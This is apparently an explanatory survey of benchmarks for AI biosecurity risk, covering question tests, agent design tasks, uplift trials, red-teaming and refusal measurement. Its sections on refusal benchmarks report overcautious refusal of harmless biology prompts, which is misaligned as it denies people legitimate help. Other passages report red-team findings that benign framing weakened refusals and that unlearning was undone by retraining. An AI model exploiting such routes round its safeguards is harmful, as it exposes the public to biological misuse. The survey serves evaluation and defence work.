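# Benchmarks for AI biosecurity risk and their coverage of operations and decisions in biological attacks

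## What is an AI biosecurity benchmark, and what is it for?

An AI biosecurity benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for estimating whether an AI model could help someone misuse biology, especially in a biological attack. Developers run these benchmarks on new models before release, and government institutes and outside researchers run their own. Most of the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text. A model that can explain why an experiment failed is useful to a student or a vaccine researcher, and possibly to someone who means harm. Biologists call knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses "dual-use".

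Concern about dual-use biology predates AI models. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) point out that scientists and officials have spent years working out which kinds of research could cause serious harm through accident or misuse. They found no comparable agreement among AI developers and policymakers about which features of a model raise the risk most. Benchmarks are one attempt to fill that gap with measurements.

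### How a benchmark works

The questions or tasks in a benchmark are called items. An item may be a multiple-choice question, a question with a short written answer, or a task that the model carries out with software tools. In the simplest case, evaluators score responses with an answer key. For written answers, experts or a second AI model grade each response against a list of criteria. Every model gets the same items under the same rules, so evaluators can compare results across models and over time. The *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, makes this comparability central to its definition of a benchmark.

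A score of 60 per cent could be poor on an easy test or excellent on one that most specialists fail, so evaluators often give the same items to people of stated expertise and use their score as a human baseline. Developers have sometimes claimed scores "above human average" without saying which humans they meant. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to say who took the human baseline test, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's. They also ask for the number of items, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the uncertainty in the result.

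OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September 2026, includes results on 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn by doing and seldom write down. The experts' most common answers gave a baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. The true figure lies between these two scores, as does the expert baseline. OpenAI also suspects that the set has reached saturation, the point at which models score so high that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and is considering retiring it.

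The model may be able to do more than even the higher figure indicates. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on capability, since better prompting, further training or more time might bring out abilities that the test missed.

Outsiders can rarely check such results item by item because publishing the questions would create an information hazard, the risk that true information helps someone do harm. A list of good questions about building a weapon is itself a kind of guide. Benchmark creators usually publish the general design and withhold the content. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, for instance, announced that a benchmark of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats would be released only after an information hazard review. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a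 government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the public report. Withholding the questions also keeps them out of models' training data.

### Trials, red teams and refusal tests

A benchmark of this kind has no human user, whereas a real adversary would be a person using the model. People can rephrase a question that went badly, notice mistakes and follow up on a promising answer. Uplift trials therefore include human users. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus an AI model, and give both groups the same tasks. The difference in performance is the uplift, or what the model adds to other sources.

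OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had access to a language model, and graders did not know which answers came from that half. This design answers a more useful question than a benchmark does, but participants needed vetting and supervised sessions of up to five hours, and OpenAI acknowledged that 100 people were enough to detect only very large effects. By contrast, a developer can rerun an automated benchmark on every new model.

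The comparison with the internet matters because much about biological weapons is already public. A model that accurately repeats public facts may change little for an adversary, though finding and combining those facts much faster would also count as uplift. Some benchmark designers therefore try to build the comparison into the test items. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) look for "diagnostic" prompts, which ordinary web search does not easily answer. A good answer from a model then suggests uplift but does not establish it, because nobody has observed a person using the answer.

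In a red-team exercise, people play the adversary so that defenders can learn from the result. They probe the model, react to its answers and try to get round its safeguards, without a fixed list of questions. This makes the method good at finding risks that nobody had thought to write an item about, but it also makes exercises hard to compare, because different teams might find different things. Staffing is difficult in biology because, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, most expert red-teamers lack the knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and most biologists have no practice in exploiting a model's weaknesses.

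A refusal test measures a model's safeguards by its refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that it declines. The Frontier Model Forum's December 2024 taxonomy of biological evaluations lists the refusal test as a form of benchmark because evaluators can run it with a fixed set of prompts. A capability benchmark instead measures what a model is able to do, and developers often run it before they add safeguards. A developer can mislead readers by reporting only the capability score of a model with its safeguards switched on. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such a model looks less dangerous than it would be if users later found a way past the safeguards.

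### The stages of an attack and the work in them

Benchmark designers need some picture of how an attack happens to decide what to test. OpenAI's 2024 study used five stages, which the company still uses in 2026. In ideation, the attacker forms and weighs ideas. In acquisition, they obtain materials and equipment, and in magnification, they produce the biological agent in quantity. In formulation, they prepare the agent for use, and in release, they expose the intended victims to it. The Forum's taxonomy adds a design stage for new or altered agents, combines magnification and formulation into a single "build" stage, and ends with amplification, in which the attacker increases the attack's social impact without changing its physical effects.

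This sequence is commonly called the threat chain, though the steps don't always happen in this order. A group that cannot obtain what it wants, for example, may return to its first ideas or give up. Ackerman and colleagues dropped the word "chain" from their own, longer version after ten biosecurity experts reviewed a draft, because the review showed that the process often loops back and can follow several alternative routes.

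The stages also mix different kinds of work. Technical aspects require biological or engineering knowledge, such as knowing how to work out why a culture has failed to grow. Operational aspects require planning, organisation and concealment. Project managers do similar planning for legitimate work when they estimate how many people a project needs and how long it will last. Decisional aspects are the adversary's choices about whether to attempt a biological attack at all and which broad course to take. For example, a group may consider a biological weapon, judge it beyond its means and drop the idea.

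In practice the three affect one another. The choice of an agent draws on biology, but it is also a decision about the course of the whole attempt. Ackerman and colleagues note that it may shape the choice of target or follow from it. Different ways of producing an agent also require different precautions against discovery. So a benchmark designer cannot test the biology alone and assume that the rest stays the same.

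### Intent, capability and the kind of adversary

Analysts of terrorism and weapons treat a threat as a combination of intent and capability, so someone with only one of the two is not, for practical purposes, a threat. Most discussion of AI and biology concerns capability, specifically whether a model gives people skills they lacked. Ackerman and colleagues argue that a model could also affect intent, because access to it may make an adversary more confident of success and so more likely to attempt an attack. Even bad advice might have this effect if the adversary believed it. In the announcement of a report on layered defences by RAND (2026), an American research organisation, lead author Steph Guerra similarly describes AI as lowering "technical, operational and motivational barriers".

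How much a model helps depends heavily on who is using it. A novice working alone lacks nearly everything, so basic explanations could be a real help. A small group can divide the labour, but it must also recruit, coordinate and keep its plans secret. Ackerman and colleagues expect a cell of home-grown extremists to attempt something unsophisticated and to ask elementary questions. A state programme already employs specialists, so it would gain nothing from answers to such questions, but it might want help with industrial production or new agents. A benchmark item may therefore show large uplift for one of these users and none for another.

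Researchers disagree about which of them deserves most attention. Ackerman and colleagues argue for focusing on low-skilled actors, who they judge are more likely to attempt an attack, stand to gain more from a model and can still do substantial harm. Pannu and colleagues would prioritise capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, because other biological attacks, however serious, do not keep spreading. A benchmark built around pandemics will lean towards advanced biology, while one built around low-skilled actors has to include simpler science and more of the planning. Dual use is hardest to handle in the second kind, because a malicious beginner and an innocent one may type the same question.

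### From scores to safeguards

Developers act on these results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the safety policies that twelve AI companies published after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Such policies typically set capability thresholds. If measurements show that a model has passed one, the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards, at a level stated in the policy. These may include filters on what the model receives and produces, monitoring of users, or tighter security against theft of the model. The policies are beginning to carry legal weight. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to supply one, and a California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own.

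OpenAI's thresholds depend partly on the type of adversary. A model reaches "High" in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI treats Astra as High, not Critical. Guerra said something similar about the whole field in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026): capabilities were advancing very fast, but "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

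OpenAI bases its High judgement partly on red-teaming, outside testing and earlier laboratory trials. The four benchmarks it reports for this threshold all concern laboratory work, either finding the fault in a procedure or supplying the know-how that a written protocol leaves out. The company's stated reason is a hypothesis that learning to work in a laboratory is one of the main bottlenecks for a novice. If that is right, a model that cannot help with laboratory work cannot help a novice very much, and it makes sense to track biology scores.

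Ackerman and colleagues doubt that it is enough. They argue that key elements of an attack are not strictly biological and that existing benchmarks do not appear to cover them robustly. They also report that frontier models gave large amounts of operational assistance in their earlier experiments, but this claim is hard to assess because they could not describe the experiments for confidentiality and security reasons. They also cannot test their account of an attack against experience. As far as they know, nobody who designs these benchmarks has planned or carried out a biological attack, so all of them reason from past cases and logic.

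The central question is whether a model's score on biology indicates the risk of an attack. The score could understate the risk if the model does poorly on laboratory questions but helps a group that has a trained scientist and doesn't know how to organise itself or stay hidden. It could overstate the risk if the model outscores experts but the people who would misuse it still lack something that no answer can supply. OpenAI made this second point about its own 2024 trial, saying that access to information is not sufficient to create a biological threat and that the trial did not test whether anyone could physically build one.

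## What do question-and-answer tests of biology measure?

Much of the published evidence on AI models and biological weapons comes from exam-style questions that a computer can mark. In a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the latest safety documents of eight AI companies and found that such questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Three sets of questions were especially widely used: the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), parts of the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench) and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Developers have used all three as evidence about biological risk, but each tests something quite different.

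### Facts close to the dangerous ones

When WMDP appeared in March 2024, developers kept most of their tests for dangerous knowledge private. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued that this held back research on reducing the danger, and they published a set of questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that anyone could download. Their consortium included the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and several universities. The paper reports 1,520 biology questions, while the version used in Ho and Berg's review has 1,273. Every question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

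Li and colleagues wrote questions about material close to dangerous knowledge, such as the research that comes before a dangerous step or one harmless-looking component of it, to limit the information hazard of a public test. Academics and technical consultants first worked out how an attacker might use a model, then wrote questions that the attacker might run into. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality, and two more judged whether a biology question was too sensitive to publish. The team also held back material on releasing a pandemic agent, so the set covers that last stage mainly through the history of weapons programmes and attacks.

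Li and colleagues used the 122 biology questions removed by the sensitivity check as a private set to test the public one. Two openly available models scored about the same on both sets. This is decent evidence that the public questions can substitute for more dangerous ones, although it comes from only two models and both sets test knowledge in the same multiple-choice form.

The main purpose of WMDP was to help researchers develop "unlearning", or altering a trained model so that it loses one body of knowledge and keeps the rest. Li and colleagues' own method compares a model's internal activity when it is prompted to act as a novice and as an expert. Further training then shifts the model in the novice direction on biosecurity text, with a penalty for changes on ordinary text. On a model called Yi-34B, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to guessing, while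 its score on a broad academic exam fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. However, the method also removed a good deal of ordinary virology, as accuracy on that exam's virology questions fell from 56.6% to 27.7%.

Researchers still use WMDP to test unlearning methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, compares methods by how far they lower the WMDP score. The test had little room to measure further gains in leading models' knowledge even when it came out, because OpenAI's GPT-4, then already a year old, answered 81.6% of the biology questions correctly. Li and colleagues compared models with random guessing and with GPT-4. Ho and Berg took the human baseline in their chart from a later study.

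Ho and Berg thought many WMDP questions resembled those in a science quiz. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they drew many biology questions from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model that has memorised a fact may do as well as one that understands it.

### Everyday laboratory research

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for science, published LAB-Bench in 2024 to measure whether models could be useful research assistants. Nobody designed it to measure danger. Developers took four parts of it for their biological risk evaluations:

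- ProtocolQA gives the model a laboratory protocol with an error in it and a disappointing result, and the model must find the change that would put things right.
- SeqQA tests the reading and handling of DNA and protein sequences.
- CloningScenarios covers the planning of experiments that copy a piece of DNA into a carrier.
- FigQA tests the reading of figures from scientific papers.

The questions were multiple-choice, which *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes as a compromise to make grading easy. It also acknowledges that some of the original tasks were unrealistic, since scientists normally see a figure inside a paper, not on its own.

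Ho and Berg had doubts about ProtocolQA in particular. The question writers inserted errors into public protocols, and these errors may not resemble the ones people make in the lab. An attacker could also look up the correct version of a public protocol. This second objection seems hard to answer when the test is to spot altered text. It matters less when someone follows a correct protocol and the experiment still fails, but ProtocolQA was not designed around that situation.

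ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios were very hard for models in 2024. Since then, models have come close to the maximum score or passed human performance on several parts of LAB-Bench. Laurent and colleagues report that models now outscore humans on CloningScenarios, but they repeat an earlier caution about the quality of the human evaluation on that part.

LABBench2 is a harder version of LAB-Bench, with more than 1,900 tasks, most of them free-response rather than multiple-choice. Some tasks require the model to find the right paper before it can read the figure. Others require it to plan a whole cloning experiment, which software then checks by simulation. Biologists with doctorates or studying for them wrote most of the literature and protocol questions, and each question went through several rounds of review. Models tested on both benchmarks scored between 26 and 46 percentage points lower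 on LABBench2.

Most of the questions were new, so the drop cannot be attributed to the format alone. But it suggests that a near-perfect score on the 2024 version came partly from help built into the questions, such as a short list of possible answers and a figure already cut out of its paper. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 does not include LAB-Bench or WMDP among its biological tests.

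### Troubleshooting in virology

That system card includes VCT, a 322-question test from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Many of the questions have images. SecureBio says the test covers the practical knowledge people need in a virology laboratory, including tacit and visual knowledge. The questions concern dual-use methods and exclude general molecular biology and anything openly hazardous.

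A typical VCT question is about an experiment that has gone wrong. The writers aimed for practically important problems whose answers are not on the internet. According to Ho and Berg, the questions then went through extensive review, and some are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on. Ho and Berg considered VCT much more informative about biological risk than the other two benchmarks because it targets tacit knowledge relevant to work with animal viruses.

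Expert virologists scored an average of 22.1% on VCT, even with internet access and only questions in their own sub-fields. That looks strangely low for a test of expertise.

The scoring rule probably explains much of the experts' low score. Each VCT question lists several statements, and a candidate gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question has seven statements and an expert judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The expert would get all seven right about 21% of the time (0.8⁷), which is roughly what the real experts scored. Random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

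The expert baseline also depends on the test conditions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial of novices with AI help, used question sets in this format with four to ten statements per question. Experts taking those tests had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask a colleague or run another experiment. The baseline therefore measures what a specialist can work out alone within half an hour, which is less than a working laboratory can do.

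Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, found that Claude models went from below the expert baseline to well above it within a year, and scores have kept rising since.

| Who took the test | VCT score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own sub-fields | 22.1% | Ho and Berg |
| OpenAI o3, the best model in June 2025 | 43.8% | Ho and Berg |
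| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, before release (April 2026) | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 59% | Anthropic |

Small gaps in this table mean little because Anthropic reports the highest score among several versions of Opus 5, including one without safeguards, while SecureBio averaged at least ten runs of a single version of GPT-5.5. That version of GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio had previously seen only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro do this.

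The model's score of 59% is almost three times the virologists' 22%, but strict marking exaggerates the difference in knowledge. On the seven-statement question above, a candidate who judges each statement correctly 93% of the time would get all seven right about 60% of the time, while one who is correct 80% of the time would do so about 21% of the time. The difference between 80% and 93% is still large, but much smaller than the difference in final scores. Strict marking can also hide useful answers. A model that gets six statements right and one wrong scores zero, whether its advice might have saved a researcher weeks or its one mistake might have ruined the experiment.

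The comparison is still meaningful because specialists answered questions from their own areas, whereas the model had to answer questions from all of them. Models now do better than individual experts at diagnosing a well-described problem from text and a picture.

### Saturation and the meaning of a high score

In Ho and Berg's chart of biology benchmarks, models mostly scored below the expert baselines in early 2023. By mid-2025 they scored clearly above them and close to full marks on most tests. Of the three benchmarks described here, only VCT was not yet saturated.

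People sometimes confuse saturation with passing the human baseline. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described VCT as saturated because the model had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. The best score was then 43.8%, and faulty questions were unlikely to account for all the remaining marks. The scores from 2026 support them, since models kept improving and Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 still score differently. However, the expert baseline of 22.1%, which Anthropic still treats as the mark of "notable" capability, no longer distinguishes between its four models in the table, because they all score at least twice that.

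Ho and Berg's main argument is that low scores on these benchmarks are more informative than high ones. A low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they call a high score "highly ambiguous". Li and colleagues reason similarly about WMDP. A model that lacks the knowledge is unlikely to help much, but one that has it may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

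A low score is not always reassuring, in part because a model may refuse questions that it could answer. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a companion to VCT on viruses of particular concern. Counting refusals as wrong answers would give it a very low score, although it did better than GPT-5.5 on the few questions it answered. Excluding refusals could make its score too high, because the questions it answered may be easier than the rest.

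Unlearning can also lower a score only temporarily. When Li and colleagues further trained a model that had undergone unlearning on cybersecurity text, its WMDP cybersecurity score recovered. They warn that relying on WMDP alone could create "a false sense of model safety". A low biology score is also not evidence of how much operational help a model can give.

High scores are ambiguous mainly because biological work is physical. Some tacit knowledge is bodily skill that people learn by handling equipment and samples, and no written test can measure it. Ho and Berg call this "somatic" tacit knowledge and consider it a fair but not decisive objection to the benchmarks. Other tacit knowledge can be put into words, and VCT measures some of it. In the expert discussions Ho and Berg looked at, virologists did not rank manual skill far above the other obstacles.

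Virologists point out that making a synthetic virus also takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. A model that can answer questions does not provide one. But Ho and Berg note that quite a lot of people already have access to such laboratories. Li and colleagues add that automation and outsourced laboratory services may make equipment less of an obstacle in future, and that some kinds of knowledge help people overcome existing obstacles.

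The objections show that a high VCT score cannot establish that an amateur could build a weapon, but they don't show that the amateur would fail. Before 2025, a sceptic could say that models lacked a trained virologist's practical knowledge, and the VCT results have greatly weakened that argument. Ho and Berg reached a similar position after considering all the evidence, including tests that companies had described too briefly to assess. They found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they thought the risk plausible enough to justify precautions.

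### One score from several tests

SecureBio has built companion tests to VCT as models have neared the top scores on older benchmarks. Its Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a Meta model, the test has 200 questions, and the median expert scored 33% on those in their own field. World Class Bio has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Models answer these in their own words, and graders check the answers against lists of points that must or must not appear.

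So many scores make it hard to tell whether models are improving overall. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* presents SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one number. The benchmarks cover tasks ranging from helping with laboratory troubleshooting to writing code for laboratory machines. The index rises clearly across successive generations of models. SecureBio wants policymakers to use such signals to notice a jump in biological ability before a model's release forces them to react.

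A combined score is useful for following a trend and depends less on the quirks of one test, but it can hide changes in the individual test scores. For example, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 scored higher on VCT than any other model it had tested. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, while the older GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% on the questions it agreed to answer. An average of the two tests would hide a gain in practical virology and a possible loss in rare expert knowledge, which could matter to very different adversaries.

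Some newer models have a lower index than older ones from the same developer because they refuse more of the questions, so a lower index may reflect stronger safeguards rather than less ability. SecureBio says the upward trend holds even when refusals count against the models, which makes the index more reliable for tracking the field as a whole than for comparing two particular models.

The index also depends on which components it includes and how much weight each one gets. SecureBio's essay doesn't list all the components or give their weights. If several components test troubleshooting, for instance, the index counts much the same skill several times. The essay's examples are all technical, so the index might not change if models became more helpful with operations.

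### What the question format leaves out

The writer of an exam question has already defined the problem, included the relevant facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones. People with a real project often ask vague questions, and sometimes the wrong ones. Li and colleagues accept that multiple-choice questions do not test whether a model would pass on what it knows in a helpful and timely way during an actual attempt, and suggest that open-ended conversations might test this better.

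Changing the question format can raise or lower scores. Models did worse on LABBench2, where most answers are free text, than on its multiple-choice predecessor, LAB-Bench. On VCT, they did better with free-text answers than when they had to select every correct statement. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the question format, even when comparing tests of the same subject.

Benchmarks that ask one question and take one answer can miss behaviour that appears in conversation. GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT questions in SecureBio's tests. But when three of SecureBio's scientists then spent about 22 hours talking to two pre-release versions of the model, they found that it often steered risky requests towards general concepts and withheld practical detail. They also found that a more innocent framing could sometimes weaken a refusal.

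The question-and-answer format also leaves out tasks that depend on one another. Laurent and colleagues say that even LABBench2 omits physical laboratory work, unclear goals and the repeated attempts that take up days or weeks of real research. A model that answers separate questions well may still be unable to complete a project. In a test of ordinary protein engineering, Anthropic asked models to plan and run a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 failed in both of its attempts, although it had scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on VCT. One attempt produced 17 designs after abandoning part of the goal, and the other produced nothing. Three runs are too few for a firm conclusion.

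Finally, the scores do not reflect how well different users could question the model. A VCT question describes a laboratory problem in a specialist's terms and includes important details that a beginner might not recognise or think to mention. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for expert researchers who have used such models a great deal.

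## What do tests of AI agents, design tools and refusals measure?

When a model answers an exam question, it produces only text that someone else must act on. Developers increasingly give models software tools, turning them into agents that can run code, search the web, open files and correct their own errors until they submit a finished product. Evaluators therefore now also set agents a task and inspect the result.

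An agent may fail at a task it could describe well in an exam, because one misread file can spoil every later step. It may also do better than its exam scores suggest, because it can look things up and check its work.

Agents might also let people without training use specialised biology software, such as programs that predict a protein's shape or propose new proteins. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND report, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) explain that many of these programs lack a simple interface. Users have to choose settings, format data and fix errors, which normally takes training. An agent might do all this for them on request.

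### Three laboratory design tasks

*ABC-Bench*, a SecureBio benchmark by Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), gives an AI agent three tasks to do on a computer. In Fragment Design, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a commercial supplier could make and that a standard laboratory method would join into a longer sequence. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes a program that makes a low-cost laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. The third task concerns the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. It is dual-use, and Liu and colleagues withhold its prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used ABC-Bench tasks to test their models.

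The agent receives instructions and a set of software tools, then submits a finished design or program. A separate program checks the submission against fixed criteria, such as whether the robot code runs and transfers the right volumes of liquid, and gives partial credit for each criterion met. Because no person or AI model judges the work, scoring is reproducible and evaluators can test new models quickly. Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task.

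Human experts also spent a total of 175 hours on the tasks. Each had a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, as well as at least a year of experience in molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task and could not use AI.

| Task | Mean expert score | Model scores | Models that refused every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
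| Fragment Design | 0.33 (12 experts) | 0.70 to 1.00 | None |
| Screening-related task | 0.22 (13 experts) | 0.39 to 0.78 | 3 of 8 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 0.20 (9 experts) | 0.51 to 1.00 | None |

Liu and colleagues report that all tested models outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. For the screening-related task, this claim is based on only four models, because three others refused every attempt and another refused more than 90%.

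At least on Fragment Design, a model could also beat the median expert with a score close to zero. The published percentiles imply that one of the 12 experts got full marks and four scored about 0.75. Those five scores alone produce the group's average of 0.33, since (1 + 4 × 0.75) ÷ 12 = 0.33, so the other seven experts must have scored zero or close to it.

Having to program probably explains much of this, because biologists normally design DNA fragments by hand or with a dedicated program, but here the experts had to write code. Liu and colleagues corrected simple errors such as wrong indentation before scoring, but still found faulty program logic as well as biological mistakes. They acknowledge that an agent can largely complete the tasks by writing code, and that experts might do better with their usual tools. The comparison is good evidence that models can turn a known biological method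 into working code more reliably than many biologists can, but much weaker evidence that they are better biologists.

The best model scores are impressive even without the comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 got full marks on Fragment Design whenever it agreed to attempt it, and two other models did so on the robot task. Models did worse on the screening-related task, for which Liu and colleagues know of no published protocol. They conclude that models apply established methods well but are weaker at solving new problems.

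Because a program that works in simulation may fail on a real machine, Liu and colleagues ran three laboratory checks of the robot task with a harmless commercial DNA kit and OpenAI's o4-mini-high model. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions and photographs of the robot, loaded the programs it wrote, and passed back the error message when a program would not start. The robot joined the DNA correctly in all three experiments, and sequencing confirmed the results. The success rate was higher than in simulation, probably because the assistant supplied error messages that the model had often not checked for in simulation. The checks show that the simulated task corresponds to real laboratory work, but they cover only one benign procedure, with a person preparing the equipment.

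One design principle of ABC-Bench is that its tasks should form a chain, with each task matching a step on a path to harm. Evaluators could then use the results to estimate whether a model would complete the whole path, although combining scores for separate steps is difficult. Liu and colleagues state that the benchmark's three tasks do not cover every step.

### Specialised software and experimental data

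Lee and colleagues tested seven models on the use of specialised biological programs. They first asked 61 questions about which program suits a given job. Of these, 32 were about a function in isolation, such as generating a protein structure, and 29 described a design goal that carried some risk. The models could search the web and answered each question twice, with and without a list of 53 programs to choose from. With the list, six of the seven models scored above 80% on the isolated functions. On the questions with a design goal, many scores were between about 30% and 70%.

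Refusals account for part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contain different questions, so the risky ones may have been harder.

Next, Lee and colleagues gave the agents the code for two programs. The agents had to use one to reproduce calculations from a published paper on viral proteins and the other to demonstrate how to redesign a known protein. Agents that attempted the tasks often succeeded, and many failures came from a single mistake in handling data. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not consistently help.

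Some failures would matter less if a person were supervising the model. For example, one model often abandoned the redesign task because it incorrectly assessed its computer as too weak. A user could probably have corrected this mistake with a short reply.

The main limit of the RAND test is that nobody checked whether any of the redesigned proteins would work. Lee and colleagues asked only for a demonstration of the software. A real design project would generate many candidates, filter them and test the best in a laboratory. The tasks were also too basic to separate the strongest models from the rest, so similar scores do not mean similar design ability.

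Researchers also have to interpret their results. *BioSecBench-Function*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, tests this skill with 111 tasks built from published data on viruses, bacteria and toxins. Without internet access, an agent must use the data to draw a conclusion about biological function, which a program compares with the known answer. LatchBio, the company that developed the benchmark, presents it mainly as a test of whether agents could help interpret a new pathogen during an outbreak.

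The developers tested 22 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's harness, answered 50.3% of questions correctly when refusals were left out. The average was 37.6%.

Some of the mistakes were failures of judgement. In one task, three measurements suggested that a virus variant escaped a candidate antibody treatment, but a different kind of measurement suggested that it did not. The right decision was to wait for another experiment, but nearly every agent rejected the treatment. Opus 5 often named the missing experiment but still rejected the treatment.

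Wang and colleagues made BioSecBench-Function deliberately hard by choosing tasks around mistakes they had already seen agents make. They also included only tasks with one answer that a program can grade, which leaves out more open-ended judgements. A score of 50% therefore does not mean that agents misread half of all biological data.

### Designs that nobody has to make

Testing a harmful design in a laboratory would mean creating the hazard, so evaluators need another way to tell a dangerous design from nonsense. Two benchmarks use different substitutes for laboratory testing.

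*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPIKE-Bench, a set of 631 prompts that ask for toxin-like proteins. Each model gives one reply without tools, so this is not an agent test. Software checks whether the model complied, whether its output resembles a natural protein and whether a classifier predicts that the protein would be toxic. Across 32 models, the share of replies that passed every check ranged from 0% to 50.7%, with a median of 11.4%.

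SPIKE-Bench's results are computer predictions, so they can separate plausible output from gibberish but cannot show that a model has designed a working toxin. Quan and colleagues caution that a protein could pass every check and still be impossible to make, fail to fold properly or have no effect. The toxicity classifier considers only which building blocks a protein contains.

*DRYLAB-Bench*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), scores AI agents' proposed protein changes against real laboratory measurements. In each of its 30 scenarios, an agent receives a protein and a harmful objective, and proposes single changes to the protein. The evaluators then look up these changes among 187,695 existing measurements, which the agent cannot see. A score of zero equals the average measured change, and each additional point is one standard deviation towards greater risk.

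The pooled score across 15 models rose from 0.359 without tools to 0.475 when the models could consult six analysis programs and revise their choices for up to four rounds. The share of proposals in the riskiest tenth of measured changes was 21.4% without tools and 23.5% with them, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

The models clearly did better than chance without tools. With tools they did modestly better still, although that gain may have come from having more chances to revise. The developers also tested extra rounds without tools, but the results were too noisy to show whether the tools themselves helped.

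DRYLAB-Bench also covers only single changes. About 16% of the proposals had no laboratory measurement, so software estimated their effects. Even a laboratory measurement describes only one property of a protein under laboratory conditions, and does not show that a whole organism would spread or cause disease.

### Willingness to answer

All these tests measure a model's capability only when it doesn't refuse the task, and refusals depend on the safeguards around the model as well as its training. In the BioSecBench-Function runs, almost every refusal from an Anthropic, OpenAI or Google model was a filter blocking the request or response rather than the model writing a refusal.

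In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) present a SecureBio benchmark that measures willingness directly. Fifteen experts wrote 542 prompts, which the developers sorted by level of risk:

- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts on narrow, extremely dangerous topics. Models should refuse these for all general users, with exceptions only for vetted safety testing.
- Biomedical DURC has 149 prompts on "dual-use research of concern". Models should refuse them for the general public but could answer verified scientists.
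- Related Biology has 144 prompts on harmless subjects, including basic questions that come close to dangerous ones. Models should always answer these.

This grading can distinguish a careful model from one that refuses anything biological. The 52 models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the prompts in the two riskier sets combined, and most answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the risky prompts most often, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Its unnecessary refusals were mostly on subjects close to the boundary.

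Refusal rates can also change quickly. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, weeks after the original runs, the rates for three of them had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points. Only one of the three had become more cautious. A refusal rate therefore describes a particular service at the time it was tested.

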